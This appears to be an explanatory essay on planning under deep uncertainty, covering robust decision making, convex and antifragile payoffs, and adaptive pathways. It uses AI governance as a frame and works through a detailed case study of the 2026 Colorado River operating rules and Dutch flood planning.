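# AI governance portfolios that gain from surprise: robust decision making, adaptive pathways and real options

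## Hedging against surprise and gaining from it

An AI governance portfolio is a set of policy measures that a government or company uses to manage AI's effects on society and judges by their combined result. It can include safety standards, monitoring, emergency powers, reserve funds and insurance. Most of these measures depend on a forecast, such as when AI systems will reach some dangerous ability or how fast firms will adopt them. A forecast break is an outcome far from that forecast in either direction. Some measures only limit the loss from a break, while others could leave society better off than if the forecast had held. Engineers, water managers and economists developed most of the tools for distinguishing these two kinds of measures while working on problems such as floods, droughts and airport capacity, before anyone applied the tools to AI.

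### Plans that rest on one forecast

Deep uncertainty exists when experts cannot agree on the probabilities of outcomes, or on the model that would give them. In its guide *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty*, the American policy research institute RAND also includes disagreement over how to value the outcomes. In roulette, by contrast, nobody knows where the ball will land, but everybody agrees on the odds, so a player can work out what each bet is worth on average. Helgeson (2018), in *Structuring Decisions Under Deep Uncertainty*, sets out what this ordinary method needs: lists of possible acts and possible states of the world, a value for each combination, and a single probability distribution over the states. The rational choice is then the act with the highest average value. Under deep uncertainty, the probability distribution is missing, and sometimes part of the lists is too.

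Planners often get around this difficulty by picking the most likely future and planning for it. The Channel Tunnel shows the risk of this approach. Most of its traffic studies left out competition from low-cost airlines and the price reactions of ferry operators, and twenty years after the tunnel opened in 1994, it still carried fewer passengers than forecast.

A plan can also go wrong when the forecast is right on average. Suppose a plant's owners expect an average demand of 100 units a year and build it to make 100. If demand is 50 in half of the years and 150 in the other half, their forecast is correct, but the plant sells 50 units in the poor years and only 100 in the good ones, an average of 75. *Improving the Lifecycle Performance of Engineering Projects* (2019), which deals with investment in liquefied natural gas, calls this mistake the "flaw of averages". The result under average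 conditions differs from the average of the results, or f(E[x]) ≠ E[f(x)].

In *Position*, a paper on AI safety, Jin and Lee (2025) measure the damage that a wrong model does. The planner chooses the policy that looks best in the model, and its regret is how much worse it performs in the real world than the policy that is truly best there. Jin and Lee call this regret the robustness gap and derive a minimum for it. Suppose the model overrates the planner's policy by at least c, misjudges the truly best policy by at most ε, and scores the planner's policy at most δ above the truly best one. The regret is then at least c − (δ + ε). For example, if the model overrates the planner's policy by 50 units, and δ and ε total 15, the regret is at least 35 units. More data of the kind that already fits the model will not help, because the error is in the states that the model treats as impossible.

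Jin and Lee go further and call catastrophic failures inevitable in complex AI systems. The theorem behind this claim proves only that in any setting with at least three states and two steps, one can construct mistaken beliefs under which the policy that looks best is catastrophic. Finding out whether a particular government or laboratory holds such beliefs would take empirical evidence.

Relying on a forecast can also cause political problems, since people who reject the forecast will usually reject the plan. Lempert (2025), in *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty and the Great Acceleration*, argues that policy methods that start from predictions can undermine trust and get in the way of good decisions. *The coordination gap in frontier AI safety policies* (2026) applies the point to the rules that AI companies write for their own most advanced models. It argues that deep uncertainty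 leads either to gridlock, because the parties cannot agree on assumptions, or to overconfidence, where a plan goes ahead and then fails when the future diverges from it.

Three methods, each covered in its own section below, avoid relying on a single forecast. In robust decision making, analysts run a plan through a computer model under hundreds or thousands of futures, look for the conditions in which it misses its goals, and revise it to make it more robust. Robustness is often measured as the share of futures in which the plan meets its goals. An adaptive pathway is a planned sequence of measures. Planners switch from one measure to the next when they reach a trigger, which is a measured value that calls for a decision or action agreed beforehand. A real option is the right, but not the obligation, to take a costly or irreversible step later.

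In *Dynamic Adaptive Planning (DAP)*, Walker and colleagues illustrate the real option with a thought experiment about Amsterdam's Schiphol airport. The airport draws up plans for a sixth runway but does not build it. Southwesterly winds nearly halve Schiphol's hourly capacity, so if climate change makes them more frequent, the airport exercises the option by starting construction. It can do the same if demand grows. If neither happens, it has paid only for the planning.

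### Convexity and antifragility

A hedge reduces the loss when a forecast fails but still leaves its holder worse off than if the forecast had held. Walker and colleagues compare hedging to buying car insurance, and an insured driver is still better off not crashing. They distinguish hedging actions from exploiting actions, which planners take now to benefit from uncertain developments, and from capitalizing actions, which planners take later, once an opportunity has appeared. One measure can both reduce losses and produce gains, as the prepared runway does if the wind changes direction or demand grows, respectively.

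A position that gains from surprise is a measure or portfolio that is worth more, after its cost, when a forecast proves wrong than when it proves right. Nassim Nicholas Taleb, a former options trader who became a professor of risk engineering, coined the term "antifragile" in *Antifragility* (2011) for the broader category of things that benefit on average from variability. His mythological example of robustness is the phoenix, which returns from the fire unchanged, and his example of antifragility is the Hydra, which grows two heads for each one it loses.

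The mathematics underneath is short. A convex payoff is one whose average over equal surprises in both directions exceeds its value at the forecast. Write f(x) for the payoff at the forecast and λ for the size of the surprise, and the test is whether this gap is positive:

gap = [f(x + λ) + f(x − λ)] / 2 − f(x)

A negative gap means that the payoff is concave. *Working With Convex Responses* (Taleb and West, 2022) applies the formula to cancer treatment, comparing two equal doses with a 120% dose followed by an 80% dose. The uneven schedule does better where the patient's response is convex and worse where it is concave. For small surprises, the gap is roughly λ²/2 times the curvature of f (its second derivative), so doubling the surprise roughly quadruples the gap.

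Jensen's inequality is the general result that, for a convex payoff, the average of the payoffs is at least as high as the payoff at the average. Taleb illustrates it with a die that pays the square of the number it shows. The square of the average roll, 3.5, is 12.25, but the average payout is 15.17. For a concave payoff, the inequality is reversed. Taleb's example is a grandmother who is comfortable for two hours at 70 degrees Fahrenheit but in danger if she spends one hour at 0 and another at 140, although the average temperature is the same. The payoff of the plant that cannot sell more than 100 units is also concave. An option's payoff is convex because its holder keeps the gains and can lose only the option's price.

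Antifragility requires small losses as well as convexity. Taleb and Douady (2012), in *Mathematical Definition, Mapping, and Detection of (Anti)Fragility*, classify payoffs by their tails, the rare outcomes at either end. A payoff is fragile if its left tail holds large losses, whatever the right tail holds. It is robust if both losses and gains are small, and antifragile only if losses are small and gains are large. Losses must be small because, as Taleb and West put it, "to do well one must first survive".

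Taleb and Douady also offer the gap as a way to detect fragility without knowing any probabilities. They write that a wrong ruler will not give a child's height but will show whether the child is growing. This is attractive under deep uncertainty, because people who dispute the odds can still agree on the shape of a payoff. But the formula takes a simple average of the two surprises, which weights them equally, and anyone who wants to know whether a portfolio will actually gain has to justify those equal weights.

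### An example with three outcomes

The numbers in this example are invented and could be in billions of dollars. With no measures in place, society gets 0 if the forecast holds, −100 in a bad surprise and +20 in a good one. A hedge costs 5 and pays 60 in the bad case. A second measure, a bet on the good surprise, costs another 5 and pays 50 in the good case.

| | Forecast holds | Bad surprise | Good surprise | Average of the two surprises |
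|---|---|---|---|---|
| No measure | 0 | −100 | +20 | −40 |
| Hedge | −5 | −45 | +15 | −15 |
| Hedge and position | −10 | −50 | +60 | +5 |

The hedge cuts the loss in the bad case by more than half, but the average over the two surprises (−15) is still worse than the forecast case (−5). With both measures, that average (+5) is better than the forecast case (−10). The bad case is still a heavy loss, though, and slightly heavier than with the hedge alone.

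We can apply two tests to the table. The *break test* compares society's result under each kind of break with its result if the forecast had held. All three rows fail it for the bad surprise and pass it for the good one. Since even the row with no measure passes for the good surprise, the margin is more informative there. It is 20 with no measure, 20 with the hedge and 70 with both. The *average test* compares the average result over the breaks with the result if the forecast had held, and only the last row passes.

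Both tests apply to society's whole result, including the damage. On its own, the hedge seems to gain from surprise, because it loses 5 if the forecast holds and gains a net 55 after a disaster. The same is true of any fire insurance policy, but the homeowner is still worse off after a fire.

A portfolio can pass the average test and still not be worth its price. Its cost is the same in every column, so it cancels out of the comparison, and the measures would pass even if they cost 500. The portfolio therefore also has to be compared with doing nothing. If the two surprises are equally likely, the pair of measures beats no measure on average as long as the probability that the forecast holds is below about 82%.

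That last claim and the average test both need probabilities, which we lack under deep uncertainty. Analysts can still work out what odds would change the verdict. With no measure, society passes the average test only if bad surprises make up less than 17% of all breaks. The hedge raises this limit to 33%, and the two measures together raise it to about 64%. Experts who could never agree on a probability may well agree on whether it is above or below 64%. Helgeson describes the same approach in a stylised study of Boston's water supply. The analysts set a goal that the reservoirs meet demand in full with 95% reliability, then worked out which combinations of rainfall and temperature would make the system miss it. Climate scientists then had to judge only whether the future would be wet enough to meet the goal or too dry.

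Some decision rules don't use probabilities, and they give different answers for this table. Dominance, which picks a plan that is at least as good as the others in every future, doesn't settle the choice, because doing nothing is best if the forecast holds, the hedge alone is best in the bad case, and the pair is best in the good case. A rule that looks only at the worst case picks the hedge alone, at −45. Regret is the gap between a plan's result in a given future and the best result available in that future. Minimising the largest regret picks the pair, whose largest regret is 10, against 45 for the hedge alone and 55 for doing nothing. The choice between the hedge alone and the pair therefore depends on how much weight one gives to the pair's worse worst case.

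In *Evidence and uncertainty*, Ben-Haim (2024) finds that this tension is general. He uses info-gap theory, which replaces probabilities with a set of possible futures that widens step by step around the best estimate. A decision's robustness is how far the set can widen before the result might fall below an essential minimum. Its opportuneness is its capacity to turn uncertainty into a windfall. Ben-Haim concludes that a decision which improves one worsens the other. If society could not bear a loss greater than 48, the hedge alone would be acceptable, but the position that gains from surprise on average would not. The conflict is a little milder in the example than in his result, since the pair beats doing nothing in both breaks and the conflict arises over the last 5 units of spending.

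To pass the break test in the bad case as well, a portfolio would need a hedge worth more than 100, the whole damage. A measure that works by preventing damage can never achieve that, because a flood wall, for example, saves at most what the flood would have destroyed. Only a payment from outside, or some benefit that the shock itself sets off, can lift society above the forecast case. Learning is the obvious candidate for such a benefit. Jin and Lee want AI developers to expose systems to rare events on purpose, in simulations or at small scale, so that failures stay recoverable and each one widens the range of conditions the system can handle. They present this as an addition to ordinary safeguards, and their case for gaining from shocks applies only to small ones.

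### Three limits

No payoff compensates for a loss from which society cannot recover. Taleb, Read and colleagues (2014), in *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)*, call such losses ruin, after the gambler who loses everything and cannot keep playing. Small risks of ruin add up with repetition. A one-in-10,000 risk looks reasonable once, but the chance of ruin is 63% for somebody who takes it 10,000 times and over 99% for somebody who takes it 50,000 times. Taleb and colleagues treat the harm as infinite, so that no finite gain can balance it at any probability, and conclude that policymakers should change the available choices until none can lead to ruin.

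Their arithmetic goes a bit too far. If every non-zero chance of ruin counts as infinitely bad, a one-in-a-million chance scores the same as an even one, and the rule cannot rank two policies that both carry some risk of ruin. A more modest version avoids this problem by keeping unrecoverable outcomes out of the average and reducing their probability before counting any gains. For AI, even the entry in the "bad surprise" column is disputed. Jin and Lee note that some researchers would halt or heavily restrict advanced AI to avoid a doomsday, while others see a tool that poses a negligible threat to human existence. The first group would not write −100 in that column, and would consider the +60 in the "good surprise" column irrelevant.

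The gain must also go to society, not only to the regulator. Suppose the 50 that the position pays in the good case comes from a levy on domestic AI firms. The treasury gains 50 and the firms lose 50, so society's result in that case is +10, not +60. The average over the two surprises falls to −20, below the forecast case of −10, and the portfolio fails the average test it seemed to pass. Taleb describes a similar problem in private companies, where bonuses give executives the upside of a firm's risks without the downside. He calls this a "free option". An agency that wins new powers and staff whenever a forecast fails holds something similar.

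The remaining limit is that hedges can create bad incentives. If the hedge paid 130 instead of 60, society would stand at +20 after the disaster and at −10 without it, so whoever held the contract would have a reason to let the disaster happen, or at least to look for it less carefully. Insurers usually refuse to pay out more than the loss for this reason. Smaller payouts can cause the same problem. For example, a safety agency whose budget grows only after accidents profits from them even while society loses. It helps to keep the payout below the damage and to direct it to someone other than the body that controls the risk. A position on the good surprise is easier to defend because its holder profits when things go well for everyone else too.

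## Colorado River rules tested against 1,200 simulated futures

The United States government recently used robust decision making, which tests plans in many simulated futures, to write new rules for the Colorado River. This is a good case for judging the method because the government published its analysis in detail, and the river then had its worst water year on record before the work was finished.

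The Colorado River supplies about 40 million people and nearly 5.5 million acres of farmland in seven American states and Mexico. Its two main reservoirs are Lake Powell, behind Glen Canyon Dam, and Lake Mead, downstream behind Hoover Dam. Colorado, New Mexico, Utah and Wyoming form the Upper Basin. Arizona, California and Nevada form the Lower Basin, which may use 7.5 million acre-feet from Lake Mead in a normal year. (An acre-foot is the volume of water that covers an acre to a depth of one foot, about 1,230 cubic metres.) The Bureau of Reclamation, the federal agency that runs both dams, needs rules for how much water to release from Powell and how much to cut deliveries when the lakes are low.

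### Why the old rules failed

The rules that expired in 2026 dated from 2007, a few years into a drought that began in 2000. Officials adopted them because the older criteria gave only general guidance for low reservoirs. The drought continued, with flows well below average in nearly half of the years from 2008 to 2025. The states and the federal government added emergency measures in 2014, 2019 and 2024, but storage kept falling. The Interior Department, which oversees the Bureau, concludes in its *Decision Framework for Colorado River Guidelines* (2026) that the 2007 rules were not robust enough.

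Part of the trouble was how planners measured risk. They simulated the reservoirs under a set of possible flow sequences and reported the percentage in which Lake Powell fell below a critical level. That percentage depends heavily on whether the sequences resemble the past 30 years or assume further drying. The Bureau of Reclamation acknowledges in *Post-2026 Operational Guidelines and Strategies for Lake Powell and Lake Mead* (2026), its final environmental impact statement, that such projections did not convey the real risks and contributed to weak protection against the drought. The Bureau has also invested in flow prediction since 2004, but with limited improvement.

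### Robust decision making step by step

Robert Lempert, Steven Popper and Steven Bankes of RAND proposed an alternative in *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* (2003), a book about very long-term planning. Analysts would compare plans across many scenarios, prefer a plan that does reasonably well in most of them to one that is best in a single scenario, and design plans that can adapt.

This kind of analysis starts by listing the goals, the available measures, the uncertainties planners cannot control, and the models that connect them. On the Colorado, the goals include keeping Lake Powell above a certain level. The measures are mainly dam releases and cuts to deliveries, the largest uncertainty is how much water the river will carry, and the central model is the Colorado River Simulation System. Analysts then simulate every plan in every future and record the results in a table with a row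 for each plan and a column for each future.

Analysts can score each plan in several ways. A satisficing score is the share of futures in which the plan meets a set goal ("satisficing" means looking for an option that is good enough). A regret score might be the plan's largest regret in any future. Analysts then search for the conditions that separate a plan's successes from its failures, a step called scenario discovery. Planners use the results to revise the plan and repeat the process.

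The Bureau first tried these ideas in 2012, in a study with RAND of long-term supply and demand in the basin. *Decision Science Can Help Address the Challenges of Long-Term Planning* (Smith, Zagona and colleagues, 2022) describes how that study used adaptation, vulnerability and robustness to design and evaluate portfolios of measures against a possible shortfall. But it was a planning study, and the 2007 rules stayed in force for another fourteen years.

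### The January 2026 draft

The Bureau of Reclamation published its draft impact statement in January 2026. An appendix, *DMDU Overview and Approach* (2026), explains the method, decision making under deep uncertainty (DMDU). Analysts combined 400 sequences of river flow with three starting levels of storage to make 1,200 futures, then simulated each plan in every future from January 2027 to December 2060. They chose the sequences to cover a broad range of conditions with few gaps, including conditions outside the historical record, and did not estimate how likely any sequence was.

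Each goal specified a quantity to track, a threshold, a preferred direction and a frequency. One goal, for example, was to keep Lake Powell's monthly level above 3,500 feet in 100% of months. That leaves a ten-foot buffer above 3,490 feet, the level below which Glen Canyon Dam cannot generate power and water can leave only through outlet pipes that engineers do not trust for long continuous use. A plan's robustness on this goal was the percentage of futures in which the plan met it.

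For scenario discovery, the Bureau used a machine-learning algorithm called the patient rule induction method, or PRIM. PRIM starts with all the futures and trims thin slices from the edges of the range of conditions, choosing slices whose removal leaves failures more concentrated in what remains. It is called patient because each slice is small. The result is a "box" of conditions that a planner can describe in a sentence, such as low flow combined with high demand.

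The Bureau wrote its own version of the algorithm, which handled one condition at a time to make the results easy to read. Analysts calculated 15 statistics for each future, such as the flow in its driest year and the average flow over its wettest decade. For each statistic, the algorithm found the cut-off at which about 90% of the futures on the safe side met the goal. The analysts then kept the statistic that, on average across the plans, best predicted failure.

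One plan, Supply Driven, would have set releases from Lake Powell at 65% of the river's average natural flow over the previous three years. The analysis found that the lake would probably fall below 3,500 feet under this plan if the driest decade averaged less than 11.9 million acre-feet a year. The worst decade on record, 2012 to 2021, averaged 11.8 million. People could therefore conclude, without agreeing on a probability, that the plan would probably fail unless the future turned out wetter than the recent past.

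The 90% applies only to futures no drier than 11.9, and some drier futures may still keep the lake high enough. A rule with a single condition also cannot account for combinations, such as a moderate drought that starts when the reservoirs are already low, which is roughly the position the river was in by the summer.

### The final comparison

The Bureau published its final impact statement on 31 July, using 400 futures and adding a preferred plan it had developed in the spring. The table gives results for all the plans. The largest cuts include assumptions about Mexico's share, and the two percentages cover 2027 to 2039. Lake Powell would probably drop below 3,500 feet at least once in 2027–2036 if the average flow over that decade were no higher than the figure in the last column.

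| Plan | Largest yearly cut (million acre-feet) | Futures with Powell always above 3,500 ft | Futures with Mead always above 975 ft | Flow at which Powell fails (million acre-feet a year) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No Action | 0.6 | 4% | 32% | 19.6 |
| Basic Coordination | 1.48 | 19% | 62% | 11.9 |
| Supply Driven, cuts by legal priority | 2.1 | 35% | 69% | 12.5 |
| Supply Driven, cuts in proportion | 2.1 | 35% | 81% | 12.5 |
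| Preferred plan, as modelled | 3.6 | 58% | 72% | 10.1 |
| Enhanced Coordination | 3.0 | 81% | 74% | 9.3 |
| Maximum Operational Flexibility | 4.0 | 94% | 77% | 8.1 |

No plan wins on everything. Supply Driven with proportional cuts is the most robust for Lake Mead and one of the weaker plans for Lake Powell. The time window matters too. Basic Coordination withstands a drier first decade than Supply Driven does, yet it keeps Powell high enough in fewer futures over the full thirteen years. (The 12.5 for Supply Driven is not comparable with the 11.9 in the January draft, which referred to the driest decade in a 34-year run.)

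The Bureau chose the share-of-futures score because experts could set a suitable goal for each resource and because the score suits the search for failure conditions. The Bureau's figures also allow a rough regret calculation. In the driest group of futures, where flows average less than 10 million acre-feet a year, Maximum Operational Flexibility keeps Powell above 3,500 feet in 87% of months, more than any other plan. The preferred plan does so in 62%, so its regret is 25 percentage points. Supply Driven has a regret of 52 points and Basic Coordination 67. Measuring regret by the size of the cuts would largely reverse the ranking, because the plans that best protect the reservoirs do so by delivering less water.

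The preferred plan fails if flow drops about 15% below the worst decade on record, so the Bureau judged it reasonably unlikely to fail by 2036. By July, however, the agency expected 2017–2026 to set a new record low of about 11.5 million acre-feet a year, which would shrink the margin to 12%. Comparing the failure threshold with the worst decade on record is easier than forecasting flows, but it still relies on the past as a guide, and this river's flow has repeatedly set new lows.

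### The August decision and the lawsuits

The winter of 2025–2026 brought the lowest snowpack since records began in the 1930s. In the spring, the government cut the year's planned release from Powell by about 1.5 million acre-feet, to 6.0 million, and decided to send up to a million additional acre-feet down from Flaming Gorge, a reservoir upstream. In June, Myskow (2026) reported in *Feds Will Soon Impose New Framework on Colorado River* that talks among the seven states were deadlocked and that the Bureau would impose a plan if they failed. The talks failed, although the Interior Secretary had brought all seven governors together several times. By August the two lakes together held 12.5 million acre-feet, the least since Powell began to fill in 1963.

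On 21 August the Interior Department (2026) announced a ten-year framework that runs to 2036. The department expects to write new operating rules about every two years within the framework's limits, which let it cut Lower Basin deliveries by up to 3.0 million acre-feet a year and release between 5.0 and 12.0 million from Lake Powell. If the states reach an agreement, the department will give it priority and can adopt it for longer than two years.

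The first set of rules, in the Interior Department's *Colorado River Guidelines for Coordinated Operations of Lake Powell and Lake Mead* (2026), covers 2027 and 2028. It cuts Lower Basin deliveries by 1.25 million acre-feet each year. If the three states complete their own sharing agreement, Arizona will lose 760,000 acre-feet, California 440,000 and Nevada 50,000. If they do not, the Secretary will divide the cut according to existing law. The rules also rely on another 700,000 acre-feet of voluntary conservation by the end of 2028. The Bureau will try to hold Powell at or above 3,510 feet. It expects to release between 6.0 and 7.0 million acre-feet in the 2027 water year, and the final figure is due in April.

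Upper Basin officials were fairly content. Wyoming avoided cuts to its own use, and a state official, Gebhart, said in a statement quoted by the news site WyoFile that the new rules "respond better to hydrologic conditions" than the old ones. Nevada sued within days, the first state to challenge the decision, which could reduce its allocation by more than 70%, according to The Salt Lake Tribune's *Nevada sues federal government over cuts to ‘already meager’ Colorado River water* (2026). The 50,000 acre-feet in the sharing agreement is only a sixth of Nevada's normal 300,000, so the state is presumably most worried about having no agreement, or about deeper cuts later.

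The suit surprised people who follow the river. Nevada's chief negotiator had warned for years against gambling on the courts (Rothberg 2026, *The Colorado River enters the courts*), and the seven states had mostly kept their disputes out of court for more than a century (Klepp 2026, *How Nevada lawsuit could impact Arizona’s Colorado River water cuts*). Anne Castle, a former chair of the Upper Colorado River Commission, calls leaving such questions to nine judges "very risky business" (KUER 2026, *‘Everybody loses’ if Colorado River compact heads to Supreme Court, experts say*).

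The United States and Mexico signed an agreement on their part of the river in early September, which Winslow (2026), in *U.S. and Mexico strike Colorado River deal*, contrasts with the states' failure. The old interstate agreements then lapsed on 1 October (Winslow, 2026, *The states' agreements for the Colorado River have expired. What happens next?*). In the Colorado River Research Group's *Colorado River Insights, 2026* (2026), published in December, the group's chair, Doug Kenney, writes that the system for adapting to changing conditions "has collapsed" and that courts are taking over from bargaining between the states.

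### What the analysis achieved

The analysis gave the parties a shared account of what would make each plan fail. The Bureau ran more than 100 robustness and vulnerability analyses covering 17 resources, from hydropower to fish, and experts from several agencies helped set the goals. The Bureau also gave six public training webinars in 2023.

The Bureau of Reclamation's *Post-2026 Operations Exploration Web Tool*, which went online in November 2023, let anyone design a set of operating rules and test it against more than 8,000 combinations of river flow, water demand and starting conditions. By November 2025, 791 people had registered and users had created 356 strategies of their own. Users are anonymous, so it is unclear from these counts whether the states' negotiators were among them.

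The plans themselves provide better evidence. The Bureau credits the tool with a major role in shaping the cuts and releases in Maximum Operational Flexibility, which began as a proposal from conservation groups. The tool also helped three federal agencies set the goals behind Powell's operations in Enhanced Coordination. These two plans were the most robust for Lake Powell, succeeding in 94% and 81% of futures. Some of that success may be circular, since the designers could tune their plans with the same river model the Bureau later used to score them. Still, they found workable combinations of measures that do far better than returning to the pre-2007 style of operation, which succeeds in 4% of futures.

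The analysis did not produce agreement on who takes the cuts, and probably could not have. A simulation can show that the basin must use less water in a dry decade, but how much of the reduction should fall on Arizona's cities or California's farms is a question of rights and fairness, and the Bureau's models used the division of cuts as an input. The most robust plans also depended on cooperation that the states were not offering. Maximum Operational Flexibility includes voluntary contributions of water from both basins, while Basic Coordination, which the Bureau designed to work without new agreements, protects Powell in only 19% of futures.

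The Bureau's results reflect the legal conflict. Under the 1922 compact, the Upper Basin states may not deplete the river's flow at Lee Ferry, just below Glen Canyon Dam, to less than 75 million acre-feet over any ten years. The states disagree about whether this obliges the Upper Basin to make up for a drought. In the driest group of futures, only No Action and Basic Coordination keep the median ten-year flow above 75 million, and they are the two worst plans for Powell. The median is 73.9 million under the preferred plan and 70.6 million under Enhanced Coordination. A plan that robustly protects Powell in a severe drought is therefore likely to increase the chance that the Lower Basin states sue.

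The new rules took effect only in October, so it is too early to say whether they will work. The method has at least changed what the government commits to. The 2007 rules lasted almost twenty years, and officials patched them repeatedly as the river dried. Under the new framework, officials expect from the start to replace each set of rules. But the two-year cycle is also a result of the failed talks, since the Bureau had intended to adopt guidelines lasting about twenty years and turned to the shorter cycle when no consensus emerged.

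### A hedge, with a small share in wet years

The rules are a hedge by the break and average tests from the previous section. They reduce the damage from a drought by protecting the dams and rationing the remaining water, but the basin is still worse off than in an ordinary year.

Wet years bring benefits even without the rules, so the rules should be judged by what they add. If forecasts show Powell ending the water year above 3,565 feet, the Bureau will add half of the excess water to the year's release and keep the rest in the lake. Lower Basin users have no right to any of the extra water released. If Lake Mead looks likely to reach 1,125 feet, the Secretary will consult the three states about larger allotments, but the rules don't guarantee an increase.

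The limits for the whole decade allow a rough convexity test. Lower Basin deliveries could fall to 4.5 million acre-feet a year or rise to 8.0 million, excluding flood-control releases. Deliveries in 2027 and 2028 are to be 6.25 million, halfway between, so the gap is zero in acre-feet. It is probably negative in value, because deeper cuts force users to give up increasingly valuable uses, while extra water in a good year goes to less valuable ones.

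Of the provisions in the rules, a storage credit called Intentionally Created Surplus comes closest to gaining from surprise. A water district that conserves water can leave it in Lake Mead and take it out in a later year, minus a one-time deduction of 10% and yearly evaporation losses of 3%. The credit becomes more valuable in a drought. However, the rules bar deliveries in any year that starts with Mead below 1,000 feet, allow the Secretary to refuse them when the lake is slightly higher, and cap total deliveries for 2026 to 2028 at 800,000 acre-feet. The holder may therefore be unable to use a credit when it is worth most. Flood releases in a very wet year can also wipe out credits. The delivery limits help protect the dams, since large withdrawals could push an already low lake below 1,000 feet, but they reduce what might have been an option with a large payoff to a modest reserve.

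### Is "good enough in most futures" good enough?

In *Tough enough?* (2022), the philosophers Andreas Mogensen and David Thorstad question robust satisficing, the rule behind this kind of scoring. Under this rule, planners choose the plan that meets its goals across a wide range of futures. One of the philosophers' worries is that the rule seems sensible only because we implicitly treat the share of futures in which a plan succeeds as its probability of success, when such probabilities are supposed to be unavailable under deep uncertainty.

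A plan's score depends on which futures the analysts include, and the Colorado figures show why this is worrying. The preferred plan protects Lake Powell in 232 of 400 futures, or 58%. If the analysts had added 100 very dry futures in which it failed, its score would have dropped to 46% with no change to the river or the plan. The Bureau says it uses the scores to rank plans, not to estimate their likelihood of success. That only partly resolves the problem, because adding futures can also change the ranking.

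If one plan succeeds in every future where another does, and in some others too, no choice of probabilities can put the second plan ahead. The results for Lake Powell come close to this. Dry conditions drive the failures, and Maximum Operational Flexibility can withstand a decade with an average flow just above 8.1 million acre-feet a year, while the preferred plan needs more than 10.1 million. The more flexible plan should therefore succeed in nearly every future where the preferred plan does, so its lead on this goal depends little on the probabilities implicitly assigned to the futures.

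The more flexible of the two plans is safer but requires deeper cuts. Whether those cuts are justified depends on the probability of a decade with flows between 8.1 and 10.1 million acre-feet. The analysis helps by narrowing a dispute about the river's whole future to one about this range, but somebody still has to judge how likely the range is. The department's claim that its plan "appropriately balances" the trade-offs rests on an unstated judgment of that probability.

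Mogensen and Thorstad also ask why a planner should settle for good enough, since one who cares about robustness could still optimise, for instance by choosing the plan with the best worst case. One reply is that outcomes sometimes get much worse below the threshold. An extra foot of water matters far more at 3,490 feet, where the turbines stop, than at 3,600. Another reply is that people who could never agree on the value of every possible lake level may be able to agree on one level that nobody wants to go below.

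Mogensen and Thorstad look for support in voting theory as well as decision theory. The voting analogy can treat each future as a voter who approves every plan that meets the goal, and the plan with the most approvals wins. A plan that is second best everywhere can then win, although it would get no votes if each future could name only its favourite. But the analogy has the same weakness as the share of futures, because every voter counts equally and the analysts decide how many voters of each kind there are.

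These replies justify satisficing where the goal marks the point at which real damage begins, but they are weaker where the goal is a convention. Under the Bureau's goal of staying above 3,500 feet in 100% of months, one bad month in thirteen years is as much a failure as a decade of low water. The Bureau's other figures, such as the percentage of months above the line, provide some of the missing detail.

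For anyone who wants to gain from surprise, the more serious flaw is that a pass mark gives no credit for results above it. In the previous section's three-outcome example, with a loss limit of 48, the hedge alone passes in all three outcomes. Adding the bet on a good surprise lowers the score to two out of three, and the score would stay there if the bet paid 500 instead of 50. A regret score does count the missed gain, because the hedge alone has a regret of 45 in the good case. Analysts who rely on the share of futures that pass will therefore tend to find good hedges and overlook positions that gain, unless they also set a goal for the good futures.

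## Adaptive flood plans on the Thames and in New Zealand

The Bureau of Reclamation expects to replace its Colorado River rules every two years, but nobody has settled what the replacements will contain. An adaptive pathway, by contrast, sets out later steps in advance, along with the measurements that would lead planners to take them. Flood agencies adopted the idea early because barriers and sea walls take decades to plan and build, and the rate of sea level rise is hard to predict. London's plan for the Thames Estuary has run since 2012, long enough to show how planners revise a pathway and what can delay one.

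### How planners build a pathway

Haasnoot, Kwakkel and colleagues (2013) combined two earlier ideas in *Dynamic adaptive policy pathways*. In the first, adaptive policymaking, planners act now and list the signs that should make them change course, as in the Schiphol runway example. The second is a way of working out which measures can follow which as conditions change. The paper illustrates the combination with a long-term water plan for the Rhine delta in the Netherlands.

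Planners start with a goal, such as keeping the chance of a flood below 1 in 1,000 a year. For each measure, they look for the condition at which it would no longer meet that goal. Haasnoot, Warren and Kwakkel (2019), in *Dynamic Adaptive Policy Pathways (DAPP)*, call this condition an adaptation tipping point. A dike might reach its tipping point when the sea has risen 50 centimetres. Engineers can often agree on that figure even while climate scientists disagree about when the sea will reach it. The dike would last 100 years if the sea rose 5 millimetres a year, but only 25 years if it rose 20 millimetres a year.

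Planners then map the sequences of measures that remain possible. The map often looks like a metro map, with time or sea level along one axis. Each measure is a line that ends at its tipping point, where planners have to change to another line. Some changes are impossible, so a city that has let developers build on the only site for a new barrier can't switch to that barrier later. A measure can also have an opportunity tipping point, when it becomes attractive, for example because its price has fallen.

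The map helps planners choose the first steps, including measures worth taking now and cheap actions, such as reserving land, that keep later pathways open.

Then they set triggers. A trigger has to come before the tipping point, early enough to leave time for deciding, designing and building. If the sea rises at a steady rate, the calculation is short:

trigger level = tipping point − (rate of rise × lead time)

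Suppose a dike fails once the sea has risen 50 centimetres, and replacing it takes 30 years. At 3.6 millimetres a year, roughly the recent rate in the Thames Estuary, the sea rises about 11 centimetres during the work, so the trigger for starting work should be 39 centimetres. At 10 millimetres a year, it should be 20 centimetres. The right trigger therefore depends on the rate of rise, which planners hoped not to have to forecast. An adaptive pathway still needs a forecast, but only over the lead time instead of a century. This helps a great deal when the next measure takes five years to build and much less when it takes thirty. Safety thresholds that trigger action on AI, which a later section covers, have the same problem.

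Once the first steps are under way, planners monitor the chosen quantities, switch pathways when a quantity reaches its trigger, and revise the map when they learn something new.

### The Dutch delta programme

The Dutch government set up its Delta Programme after a state committee warned in 2008 that the country had to prepare for a faster rise in sea level. The programme has its own commissioner, who reports to parliament every year, and its own fund, which started at roughly €1 billion a year. In 2014 the government adopted a set of long-term decisions on flood protection, fresh water and the main regions of the delta, and it reviews them every six years.

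While looking for tipping points, researchers found that a rising sea would probably threaten the freshwater supply of the western Netherlands before it threatened the flood defences, because salt water would reach the places where the region takes in river water. This was a useful surprise, which a plan concerned only with the height of dikes would have missed.

The Dutch fund may matter as much as the planning method. When the Dutch reach a trigger, they have money set aside and an official whose job is to propose how to spend it. Neither the Thames plan, which predates the 2014 Dutch decisions, nor New Zealand's councils have an equivalent fund.

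### The Thames Barrier's two limits

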